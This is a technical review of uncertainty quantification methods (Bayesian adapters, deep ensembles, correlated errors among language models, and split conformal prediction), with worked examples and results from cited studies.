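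They fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA and tested them on five MMLU subjects. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 92.4% on OpenBookQA to 57.3% on physics. Every method's ECE rose, as the table shows. BLoB remained better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning, but temperature scaling was better calibrated than BLoB on every subject except biology. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE on physics, possibly in part because it was underconfident. At 14 billion parameters it was clearly underconfident on OpenBookQA, and a method that is underconfident on easy questions can appear well calibrated on hard ones. Samplawski and colleagues consider this a poor test because the scores depend mostly on what the model learned in pretraining.

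For a cleaner comparison, they presented the same logic problems as either drawn circuits or written formulas, trained on one form and tested on the other. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on circuits and tested on formulas, accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning fell only from 84.2% to 82.3%. In the opposite direction, it fell from 84.0% to 64.5%. BLoB kept accuracy at 74.0% in that direction but was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.145 against 0.108 for ordinary fine-tuning. BLoB's accuracy advantage was also inconsistent across model sizes. On the move from circuits to formulas, it scored 80.3% against 66.0% for ordinary fine-tuning at 4 billion parameters, but 66.4% against 78.4% at 1.7 billion.

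Some of these models may not have been solving the circuits at all. At 4 billion parameters, models trained on formulas with several of the methods scored exactly 61.3% on circuits with every seed, while the pretrained model in the headroom comparison scored 38.7%. These two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the trained models gave the same answer, "true" or "false", to every question and the pretrained model always gave the opposite answer.

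The remaining test added random noise to SLAKE's radiology images, up to a standard deviation of 128 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary fine-tuning still gave confident (low-entropy) predictions on the images it got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. High entropy on wrong answers is desirable, but a method could also achieve it by lowering confidence on every image. None of the benchmark's measures (accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score) isolates how well a method's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

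### Choosing which examples to label

The clearest benefit came in active learning, where a model's uncertainty decides which examples people should label next. Samplawski and colleagues began with 10 labelled questions from SymbolicRegressionQA and trained an adapter from scratch for 1,000 steps. They then scored 1,000 random unlabelled questions, added the 10 highest-scoring ones to the training set with their labels, and repeated the process. Methods that make a single prediction used the entropy of that prediction as the score. The Bayesian methods used the standard entropy-based estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is higher when plausible adapters disagree about a question than when the question is merely ambiguous.

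All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had better NLL than the single-prediction methods, including temperature scaling. ScalaBL did especially well. BLoB, which was among the best on the older tests, did only about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimated curvature poorly because it had so few examples.

These methods may have achieved better NLL because they chose more informative questions, or because they overfit less on a few dozen examples, regardless of which questions they chose. Samplawski and colleagues favour the second explanation for ScalaBL, whose small set of random numbers may restrain training. Their advice is consistent with either explanation. They recommend that a developer who mainly wants a calibrated classifier collect a validation set and fit a temperature, and they consider Bayesian adapters most promising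 when the base model knows little about the task and labels are few.

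## What does disagreement within an ensemble reveal?

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The ensemble's answer is the average of their predictions. Differences between the predictions are a warning, because networks that assign different probabilities to the same event cannot all be right. A Bayesian head compares alternatives only in the last layer, so it cannot distinguish a doll's house from an ordinary house if their features match. Each member of a deep ensemble learns its own features, so some members may be able to distinguish them.

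### The procedure

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a short recipe:

1. Choose a network that outputs probabilities, and a training loss that favours true ones, such as NLL or the Brier score.
2. Make several copies, five by default, and give each its own random starting weights.
3. Train every copy independently on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
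4. For a new input, run all the copies and average their probabilities.
5. Compare each copy's prediction with the average.

For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose two networks estimate the price of a house at 3.0 and 3.4, in units of $100,000, each with a variance of 0.25. The combined estimate is 3.2 and its variance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. If the estimates were 1.2 and 5.2, the combined estimate would still be 3.2, but its variance would be 4.25.

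Older ensembles, such as random forests, often train each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse, and that random starting weights and a random order of examples produced enough variety. They also tested adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples, changed slightly to raise the network's loss. It helped on some datasets but not on others.

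### The original experiments

The main alternative at the time was Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off random units of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so repeated runs of one network give different predictions, which the engineer can average and compare like those of an ensemble.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. With the same number of predictions, ensembles had lower error, NLL and Brier scores. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one network had an error of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959. An ensemble of five had 19.1% and 0.809, and an ensemble of ten had 18.7% and 0.789, so the second five networks added little.

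The results on ten regression datasets were more mixed. The ensemble's NLL was usually as good as Monte Carlo dropout's or better, but its predictions were sometimes less accurate. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, the ensemble had a better NLL than dropout (1.38 against 1.99) but a worse root-mean-square error (2.09 against 1.66). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues thought the ensemble was less accurate because they had trained it for NLL rather than squared error.

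The experiment closest to a monitor's job trained networks on digits and tested them on letters. No answer could be right, so a good monitor would report low confidence. Monte Carlo dropout still gave almost certain predictions for some letters, whereas the entropy of the ensemble's predictions rose quickly as it gained members. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

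These experiments used small networks by current standards, but later comparisons mostly supported their results. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, with better calibration, accuracy and detection of unfamiliar inputs than approximate Bayesian methods. According to the review and a 2021 study by Rahaman and Thiery, this advantage narrows when the individual members are properly calibrated. Part of the early advantage may therefore have come from correcting overconfidence, which temperature scaling does with much less computation.

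### Why members agree on familiar inputs and differ elsewhere

Training pushes every member towards the same labels on the same examples, so the members give similar predictions for those examples and for inputs like them. The loss has no term for other kinds of input, so predictions for those depend on each member's random initial weights and the order in which it saw the examples.

The house-price model from the previous section has one weight for detached houses and another for sea views, and its training data are six detached houses without a view. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature. The sea-view feature is 0 for all six houses, so the sea-view weight stays at its random starting value. After training, all ensemble members give the same estimates for detached houses without a view. For a house with features (1, 2), any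 two members' estimates differ by twice the difference between their starting sea-view weights.

If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the estimates for this house is 2² × 1² = 4, close to what the Bayesian head gave. If the engineer reduces that standard deviation to 0.1, the variance is only 0.04, even though the members have learned equally little about sea views in both cases.

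*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) derives a general formula for the variance of an ensemble whose models fit their training data exactly. The variance is α²‖P_N x‖², where α is the scale of the starting weights and P_N x is the part of the input x that the training data leave undetermined. Young's experiments matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. Disagreement can therefore show which inputs depend on undetermined weights, but its size also depends on α, which has nothing to do with the data. A developer needs labelled examples to interpret a given amount of disagreement.

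In large networks, different starting weights can lead training into separate basins, which are regions of weights with low loss. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) gives this as the reason why disagreement reflects what the data leave undetermined. The starting weights seem to matter more than the order of the training examples. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that, in small language models, varying both increased disagreement by only about 4% compared with varying the starting weights alone.

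### Measuring disagreement in bits

For classification, the usual measure of disagreement is the epistemic part of the entropy split described earlier. If p₁, …, p_M are the members' predictions and p̄ is their average, then

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

where H is the entropy. The table applies these formulas to four members that answer a yes-or-no question.

| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Average | Total uncertainty | Members' average entropy | Disagreement |
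|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

On the standard reading, all the uncertainty in the first row is aleatoric and nearly all of it in the second is epistemic.

Ensemble members can agree even when their uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that the right data could remove it. Young describes a learner whose training examples all come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In another region, a hidden bit fixes the label. A single example from the second region would reveal the hidden bit, but no amount of data from the first would. Young proves that if training leads every member to the best possible prediction, as it can in models trained across many related problems, they will all predict 0.5 in the second region. Disagreement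 is then zero, although all of the uncertainty, one full bit, is epistemic.

Suppose the right answer in the last row of the table is "no". All four members are then confidently wrong, but the monitor gets the same numbers it would get if they were all right, and adding more members that make the same mistake doesn't help.

Ensemble members can share an error for several reasons. If every picture of a mushroom species in the training set has the same wrong name, all the members learn that name. Members with the same architecture can also share its limitations. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of linear models fitted to a strongly curved relationship, where every model misses the curve and the ensemble counts the resulting error as aleatoric uncertainty. Language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can also share its errors, as Bayesian adapters do.

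### How often current models share errors

Language models from different companies may not be independent members of an ensemble, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. Across 349 models on the other, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13%.

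A monitor that raises an alarm when two models disagree would therefore miss 60% of the cases on the first leaderboard where both are wrong. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

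Later tests gave similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. Mixing providers therefore added almost no independence. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate.

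Correlations are higher for numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Even perfect forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated, because they would all err in the same direction when an unlikely event happened. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using estimates of fixed quantities. The errors of its 15 small models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors in the answer key explained little of this correlation.

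Correlation between models' errors limits how much averaging can reduce the variance. If M estimates have errors of equal variance and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging the estimates multiplies the variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/M. With five models whose errors are independent, the variance falls to 20% of its original value. With five models and a correlation of 0.65, it falls only to 72%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 65%.

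Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models in an ensemble are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and no pair's errors are correlated. If all three models' errors are independent, they are all wrong on one question in eight. If either none or exactly two of the models are wrong on each question, all three are never wrong together. If either exactly one or all three are wrong on each question, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

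Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on 17 (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number of problems, and since a program checked the answers against a key, any errors in the key would also look like joint failures. A router or vote that chooses among the models' answers could not have been right on any of these problems, but a monitor might still have caught some of them, because models can give different wrong answers to an open question.

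### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble multiplies the cost of training, storage and prediction by its number of members. Cheaper designs train only part of the model separately. For five members, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Separate parts | Training | Storage | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | All weights | 5 full runs | 5 models | 5 full passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | 1 full run | 1 model | 5 full passes |
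| Layer ensemble | Last layers | About 1 full run | 1 model with 5 last layers | 1 full pass and 4 extra last layers |
| Adapter ensemble | Adapters | 5 fine-tuning runs | 1 model and 5 adapters | 5 full passes |

Methods that save computation usually make an ensemble less diverse. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that all the variants in Monte Carlo dropout come from one trained set of weights, whereas independent training explores different regions of the loss landscape. This may be why dropout remained so confident about some of the letters in the 2016 experiment.

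A layer ensemble needs by far the least computation at prediction time, but its last layers all use the same features, so feature collapse can keep all of them from detecting an unfamiliar input. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) suggests repulsive last-layer ensembles, in which training pushes the members apart, to keep them diverse with fewer resources.

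Training ensemble members to differ does not necessarily reveal more missing knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized similarity between members in full ensembles of small language models. Disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual members became worse, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble. Much of the additional disagreement came from errors that the penalty caused.

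Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much diversity is lost when members have part of their training in common. They trained small models to predict text one character at a time, made copies partway through, and continued training each copy with the data in a different order. The share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent models, was roughly

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b is the amount of training before the split and T is the total. Splitting halfway loses about 63% of the disagreement, and splitting with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%.

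Ensembles of LoRA adapters lost even more disagreement than ensembles of ordinary copies. When the copies split after 62.5% of training, the formula implies that they kept about 30% of the disagreement between independent models. Pairs of adapters trained from the same point kept between a quarter and a half of that, or roughly 8–15% of the disagreement between independent models. Raising the adapters' rank made each model better, but the pairs still disagreed less than half as much as ordinary copies.

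These models were very small, and the law may not hold for larger ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also mention a 2026 study by Mühlematter and others in which adapter ensembles had good diversity and calibration on classification tasks. That study compared them with other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, so the two results can both be true. An adapter ensemble may capture much of the uncertainty from fine-tuning but miss the uncertainty that separate pretraining would reveal.

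### Would one larger network do as well?

Instead of training an ensemble, an engineer could train one larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set with the same classes. Ensembling and widening also tended to improve predictions on the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 in the first set and 0.76 in the second.

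Abe and colleagues then tested whether disagreement detects unfamiliar data. They measured disagreement in 13 ensembles on familiar pictures and on pictures from changed datasets, some of them blurred or foggy. Disagreement was higher on the changed pictures, as the usual account predicts, but the difference nearly vanished when they compared pictures on which the individual members were equally uncertain. Disagreement had risen because each member had become less certain, so it added almost nothing to the members' own uncertainty as a sign that a picture was unfamiliar.

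This is strong evidence against treating disagreement as a special detector of changed data, but it comes only from changed datasets that contained the same classes as the training data. Ensemble members have more room to differ when inputs belong to new classes, as in the 2016 test that gave letters to digit classifiers.

Abe and colleagues also examined 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, and found that performance on familiar data largely predicted performance on changed data. Ensembles, including those that mixed architectures, followed the same trend as single networks. The researchers accept that ensembling reliably improves a network, and that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. But they object to the belief that an ensemble offers protection that a better single model could not.

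For language models, the evidence now favours a single larger model over an ensemble that uses the same resources, though this may change. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs and triples of models with single models of the same total size or training compute. Most ensembles had a higher loss, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. On specialised text such as chess games and mathematical proofs, some ensembles already had a lower loss. Their equations predict that this advantage will eventually become more widespread if the trends continue at sizes they did not test. They also cite a 2026 study led by Konwoo Kim in which ensembles beat larger single models when training reused the same data many times.

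Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether disagreement could identify predictions with room for improvement. They estimated how much each prediction could still improve by comparing it with a stronger model's prediction. Among the larger public models, disagreement ranked predictions by this estimate better than a single model's entropy did. Because the test used the stronger model's predictions in place of the truth, it could not detect mistakes that the stronger model shared with the ensemble.

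### Does disagreement vanish as models grow?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes a different problem, which he calls epistemic uncertainty collapse. If the four members that predicted 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 are grouped into two pairs, each with one 0.99 and one 0.01, both pairs average 0.5, so the pairs don't disagree. The 0.92 bits of disagreement remain inside the pairs, where a monitor that compares only the averages cannot detect them. As groups get larger, their averages become more alike, and disagreement between groups approaches zero.

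Kirsch demonstrated the effect with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which he divided into groups of up to 12. Members of larger groups disagreed less with each other about photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers had not been trained to recognise. Their disagreement was also slightly less effective for distinguishing these photographs from familiar pictures.

He suspects that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, he trained groups of ten simple networks of different widths on handwritten digits. Disagreement fell as width increased, while accuracy hardly changed. He also extracted ten partial networks from a single wide one by selecting different subsets of its weights, and they recovered much of the lost disagreement.

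These results are consistent with Kirsch's explanation, but he acknowledges that they don't prove it. Less disagreement also doesn't always make a monitor worse. In the same experiment, wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, because the ranking of inputs improved even as all the scores fell. He notes that another study found detection got markedly worse on CIFAR-10, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

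The members of some ensembles barely disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that process data made of connected points, such as sensors along roads. Despite their different initializations, the members made nearly the same predictions, even on changed data where their errors grew. In those conditions, ensembling improved negative log-likelihood (NLL) by less than 3%.

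In language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a gradual decline and no sudden collapse. They split a model's avoidable loss, which a perfect predictor would not have, into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part is how much lower the ensemble's loss is than its average member's, and it grows as the members disagree more. The invisible part is the avoidable loss that the ensemble still has, including every error its members share.

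Across several families of public models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the visible part of the error by about 24–37% and the invisible part by about 42–53%. Disagreement therefore shrank as models grew, but it accounted for a growing share of the remaining error. This partly answers Kirsch, since some of the drop in disagreement reflects knowledge the larger models have gained.

The size of that increase is uncertain because nobody knows the loss of a perfect predictor of text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to estimate it, and under some plausible estimates the visible share rises only slightly. The fall in disagreement doesn't depend on that estimate. It means that an alarm with a threshold chosen for small members will go off less often with larger ones, so a developer who upgrades an ensemble has to reset the threshold using labelled examples.

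## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers that contains the right answer with a probability the engineer chooses in advance. With a 10% error target, the sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Bayesian heads and ensembles have no comparable guarantee, because the size of their uncertainty estimates depends on a prior, an approximation or the scale of the random starting weights. The conformal guarantee requires labelled examples that the model did not train on, and it assumes that new cases are exchangeable with those examples.

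Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik introduced the method in 1998. Early versions tried every candidate label for a new input and recalculated the scores of all the data each time, which for a neural network could mean retraining it once per label. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and colleagues proposed a version that trains the model only once, now called inductive or split conformal prediction. It is the usual choice for neural networks.

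### The split procedure

1. Train the model and freeze it. Set aside n labelled examples that it has not trained on, the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score S(x, y), which is higher when answer y fits the model's prediction for input x less well. A common choice for a classifier is one minus the softmax probability of y.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for every calibration example and sort the scores.
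4. Choose an error target α and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the k-th smallest score.
5. For a new input, compute the score of every candidate answer and return all the candidates whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 calibration examples and the error target is 10%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 to the three labels for a new input, their scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90, and the set contains the first two labels.

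The same steps work for regression. If the score is the distance between the true value and the prediction, the set is an interval that extends by the threshold on either side of the prediction.

A very small calibration set gives no usable threshold. With a 10% target error rate and eight examples, k is 9 but there are only eight scores, so the prediction set must include every possible answer. The minimum is nine examples for a 10% target and 99 for a 1% target.

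### Why the guarantee holds

The proof only requires counting ranks. The 19 calibration scores and the score of the new input's true answer make 20 scores. Exchangeability means every order of the 20 cases is equally likely, so if no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20.

The set contains the true answer when the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. If the new score ranks 18th or lower among all 20, at most 17 calibration scores are below it, so it passes. If it ranks 19th or 20th, at least 18 calibration scores are below it, so it fails. It passes for 18 of the 20 equally likely ranks, a probability of 90%. In general,

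P(the set contains the truth) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

and rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage.

The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new case. With 20 calibration examples, an engineer might take the 18th smallest score, since 90% of the scores don't exceed it. Coverage would then be 18/21, or 85.7%. The formula gives the 19th smallest score, which raises coverage to 19/21, or 90.5%.

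Tied scores can only raise coverage, provided that step 5 accepts a score equal to the threshold. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) accept only scores less than the threshold. This stricter rule makes no difference when all the scores are distinct, but it can leave out too many true answers when many are tied.

The guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of the data's distribution. A classifier that assigned probabilities at random would still reach 90% coverage, but its sets would contain about 90% of all the labels. A better model or score makes the sets smaller at the same coverage.

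However, the calibration examples must be new to the model. A network usually gives very high probabilities to the true labels of its training examples, so calibrating on those examples would set the threshold too low. The argument also fails if conditions change after calibration, because the new score is then no longer equally likely to have any rank.

### Coverage is an average

The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as new cases, so the threshold from one calibration set can give coverage below the target. Suppose the target is 90%, the cases are independent and their scores don't tie. With 19 calibration examples, about 42% of calibration sets give long-run coverage below 90%, and about 8% give coverage below 80%. Coverage varies less with more examples, and with 2,000 of them and a 95% target, its standard deviation is about half a percentage point.

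A larger calibration set does not make coverage equal across different kinds of input. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and their prediction sets contain the truth 99% of the time, while for the other 20% the sets contain it only 54% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%, which exactly meets a 90% target. Statisticians call this overall figure marginal coverage and the figure for a given kind of input conditional coverage.

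In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction*, Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2023) measured error rates on CIFAR-10, both overall and by class. With an error target of 5%, basic conformal prediction missed the true label for 5.07% of all images, but the rate was 0.7% for frogs, 7.6% for birds and 8.6% for horses.

Without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee at least 90% coverage at every individual input and still give useful sets. An input such as a photograph almost never recurs, so the calibration data contain no labels for that exact input. They therefore cannot rule out a distribution that is the same everywhere else but has a different label in a tiny region around that input. To be valid for all such distributions, a method has to include every possible label with a probability of at least 90% at almost every input. It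 could do so by returning all the labels nine times out of ten and an empty set the rest of the time, which would be useless. In regression, the intervals would have infinite average length.

Group-conditional methods give a weaker guarantee that holds for each of a limited number of groups. The engineer chooses the groups before calibration, sorts the calibration examples into them and computes a separate threshold for each. The rank argument then applies within each group. In the earlier example, the easy and hard cases would each get at least 90% coverage, with smaller sets for the easy cases and larger sets for the hard ones.

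The system must identify which group a new input belongs to, such as which hospital an X-ray came from. The true label is unknown at prediction time, so when groups are based on it, the method calculates one threshold per label and compares each candidate label with its own threshold. With enough calibration examples, this would raise coverage for horses to the target.

Each group needs its own calibration examples. If 20% of cases are hard, a calibration set of 19 contains about four of them, too few to set a threshold at a 10% target. Coverage within a group is still an average, so it may be below 95% for horses in fog even if it is at least 95% for horses overall. Dividing the groups further leaves fewer examples in each, and making every input its own group would require guaranteed coverage at every input, which is impossible.

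### What the size of a set indicates

A large set is a sign of uncertainty, because several answers fit the model's prediction well enough to pass the threshold. But the size of the set doesn't measure the probability that the top answer is right. With the threshold of 0.70 from the first example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a set of one label, and so do 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22. If the model is well calibrated, the top answer is right 98% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second.

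One-label sets can also be right less than 90% of the time. Suppose 60% of inputs get one-label sets, which are right 85% of the time, and the rest get two-label sets, which contain the truth 97.5% of the time. Overall coverage is still 90%. That coverage does limit how often one-label sets can be wrong. Only 10% of all sets miss the truth, so if 60% of sets have one label, at most 10/60, or 16.7%, of those can be wrong.

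Prediction sets can be empty. In one of Bethell and colleagues' experiments, a network misclassified only 1.1% of handwritten digits, but the conformal error target was 5%. The sets contained 0.95 labels on average and omitted the correct label 5.01% of the time, because the threshold was so strict that for some images even the network's top label didn't meet it. Set size therefore depends on the chosen error target as well as the input. A system that needs the probability that a particular answer is right needs a calibrated confidence.

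### Dropout and conformal prediction on Fashion-MNIST

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) tested conformal prediction and Monte Carlo dropout separately on the same two image networks. It used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothes in ten classes, with 60,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 8,000 for testing. The larger network, H-CNN VGG16, has about 90 million trainable weights and sorts each picture into a broad category, such as tops, before choosing a class. The other network, GoogLeNet, has 6 million weights. The dropout versions averaged 50 predictions per picture, while conformal prediction used the ordinary networks and a 5% error target.

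Both networks reached 95% coverage. The table shows the study's accuracy and calibration figures, along with the share of one-label sets and the average set size, both calculated from the study's counts.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with dropout | One-label sets | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-CNN VGG16 | 93.0% | 5.66% | 5.61% | 94.4% | 1.06 |
| GoogLeNet | 89.7% | 2.82% | 1.37% | 80.4% | 1.22 |

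Dropout halved GoogLeNet's calibration error but hardly changed the larger network's, which was overconfident and gave nearly the same prediction in every pass. Conformal prediction reached its target on both networks because it sets its threshold from labelled examples, which adjusts for overconfidence. It needs 2,000 of these examples, but each prediction takes one pass through the network, compared with 50 for dropout.

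GoogLeNet had the lower calibration error, but H-CNN VGG16 had the smaller prediction sets, which are more informative at equal coverage. GoogLeNet was less accurate, so it may simply have needed more labels to reach the same coverage, although Ruijs and colleagues interpret its larger sets as a greater ability to signal uncertainty. For both networks, one-label sets were wrong less often than predictions overall. Given 95% coverage, at most about 5.3% of them could be wrong for H-CNN VGG16 and 6.2% for GoogLeNet, compared with overall error rates of 7.0% and 10.3%.

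Ruijs and colleagues also compared each picture's set size with the entropy of its dropout predictions. For H-CNN VGG16, the two rose together. For GoogLeNet, the relation was weaker, and many low-entropy pictures had sets of several labels. The two measures should differ somewhat, because the entropy came from the average of 50 dropout passes and the sets came from the ordinary network.

Shirts were the hardest class for both methods, probably because they look like T-shirts, pullovers and coats. GoogLeNet classified 670 of 1,000 shirts correctly. Overall coverage of 95% does not guarantee 95% coverage for shirts, so a shop that needed that guarantee for shirts would have to set a separate threshold for them.

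### Bayesian and ensemble scores inside the procedure

An engineer does not have to choose between these methods, because the rank argument works for any score. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the average probability that the members of an ensemble give a label. For regression, a common choice is

S(x, y) = |y − ŷ| / σ

where ŷ is the prediction and σ is its standard deviation, from a Bayesian head or from the spread of an ensemble. If q is the threshold, the interval is ŷ ± qσ, so it widens where the model is less certain.

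In the earlier house-price example, the Bayesian head's standard deviation was about $54,000 for an ordinary house and $207,000 for one with a spectacular view. The head's own 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of its estimate, which is right only if its Gaussian assumptions hold. Suppose conformal calibration with a 5% error target replaces 1.96 with q = 2.5. The head was then overconfident, and the intervals widen from $106,000 to $135,000 on either side of the estimate for the ordinary house and from $406,000 to $518,000 for the house with the view.

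This also removes the dependence on starting-weight scale that Young identified in ensembles. If every σ is half as large, every score doubles, q doubles too, and the intervals stay the same. But calibration cannot correct how σ varies across inputs. Because of feature collapse, the head gives a doll's house the same σ as an ordinary house, so their intervals have the same width. If doll's houses are rare, the intervals could miss nearly all doll's house prices and still reach the overall coverage target.

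Bethell and colleagues' regression tests show how much calibration can matter. They trained networks to predict the range that contains the middle 90% of outcomes. On a dataset of concrete strength, the ranges contained the true value only 20.6% of the time. Dropout raised this to 71.5%. An established conformal method, which widens or narrows both ends of the range by an amount learned from the calibration set, reached 90.3%.

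MC-CP combines dropout with conformal prediction. It repeats dropout predictions until their variance settles, up to 1,000 passes, and builds the prediction set from their average. On CIFAR-10 this took about 500 passes per image, which cut the time from 36 to 18 seconds. On five image datasets with a 5% error target, the sets missed the correct label between 0.3% and 4.0% of the time.

Larger sets can push the error rate this far below target, so a lower rate is not automatically an improvement. On CIFAR-10, MC-CP missed the true label 1.5% of the time with an average of 4.11 labels per set, while basic conformal prediction missed it 5.1% of the time with 3.53. On CIFAR-100, MC-CP did improve on the basic method, because it missed the true label less often (3.5% versus 4.9%) with the same average set size of about 39 labels.

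The guarantee also may not hold for Bethell and colleagues' published algorithm, because it computes the calibration scores without dropout but averages dropout predictions for new images. The two kinds of score may have different distributions, so the rank argument does not apply. Running the same dropout procedure on the calibration images would fix this.

Averaging discards information about how stable a label's score is. Zeng and colleagues give an example with two candidates whose scores vary from one version of a model to the next. One has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and the other has an average of 0 and a variance of 1,000. The second has a lower average but still scores higher than the first nearly half the time, and a single prediction isn't enough to tell that its high score was luck.

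Their remedy is a nonconformity score called the r-value. They collect many predictions for the same input, from sampled adapters or reworded prompts, and count how often each label ranks among the top one, two, three and so on. The more often a label ranks near the top, the lower its r-value and the more easily it enters the prediction set. Since they compute r-values the same way for calibration and new cases, the usual guarantee applies.

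They tested this on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text descriptions, using paraphrases of the class descriptions to vary the scores. All the methods came close to their 95% coverage target. On ImageNet, standard conformal prediction needed 10.1 labels per set. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases before calibration reduced this to 6.9, and the r-value reduced it to 5.7, so most of the improvement came from averaging.

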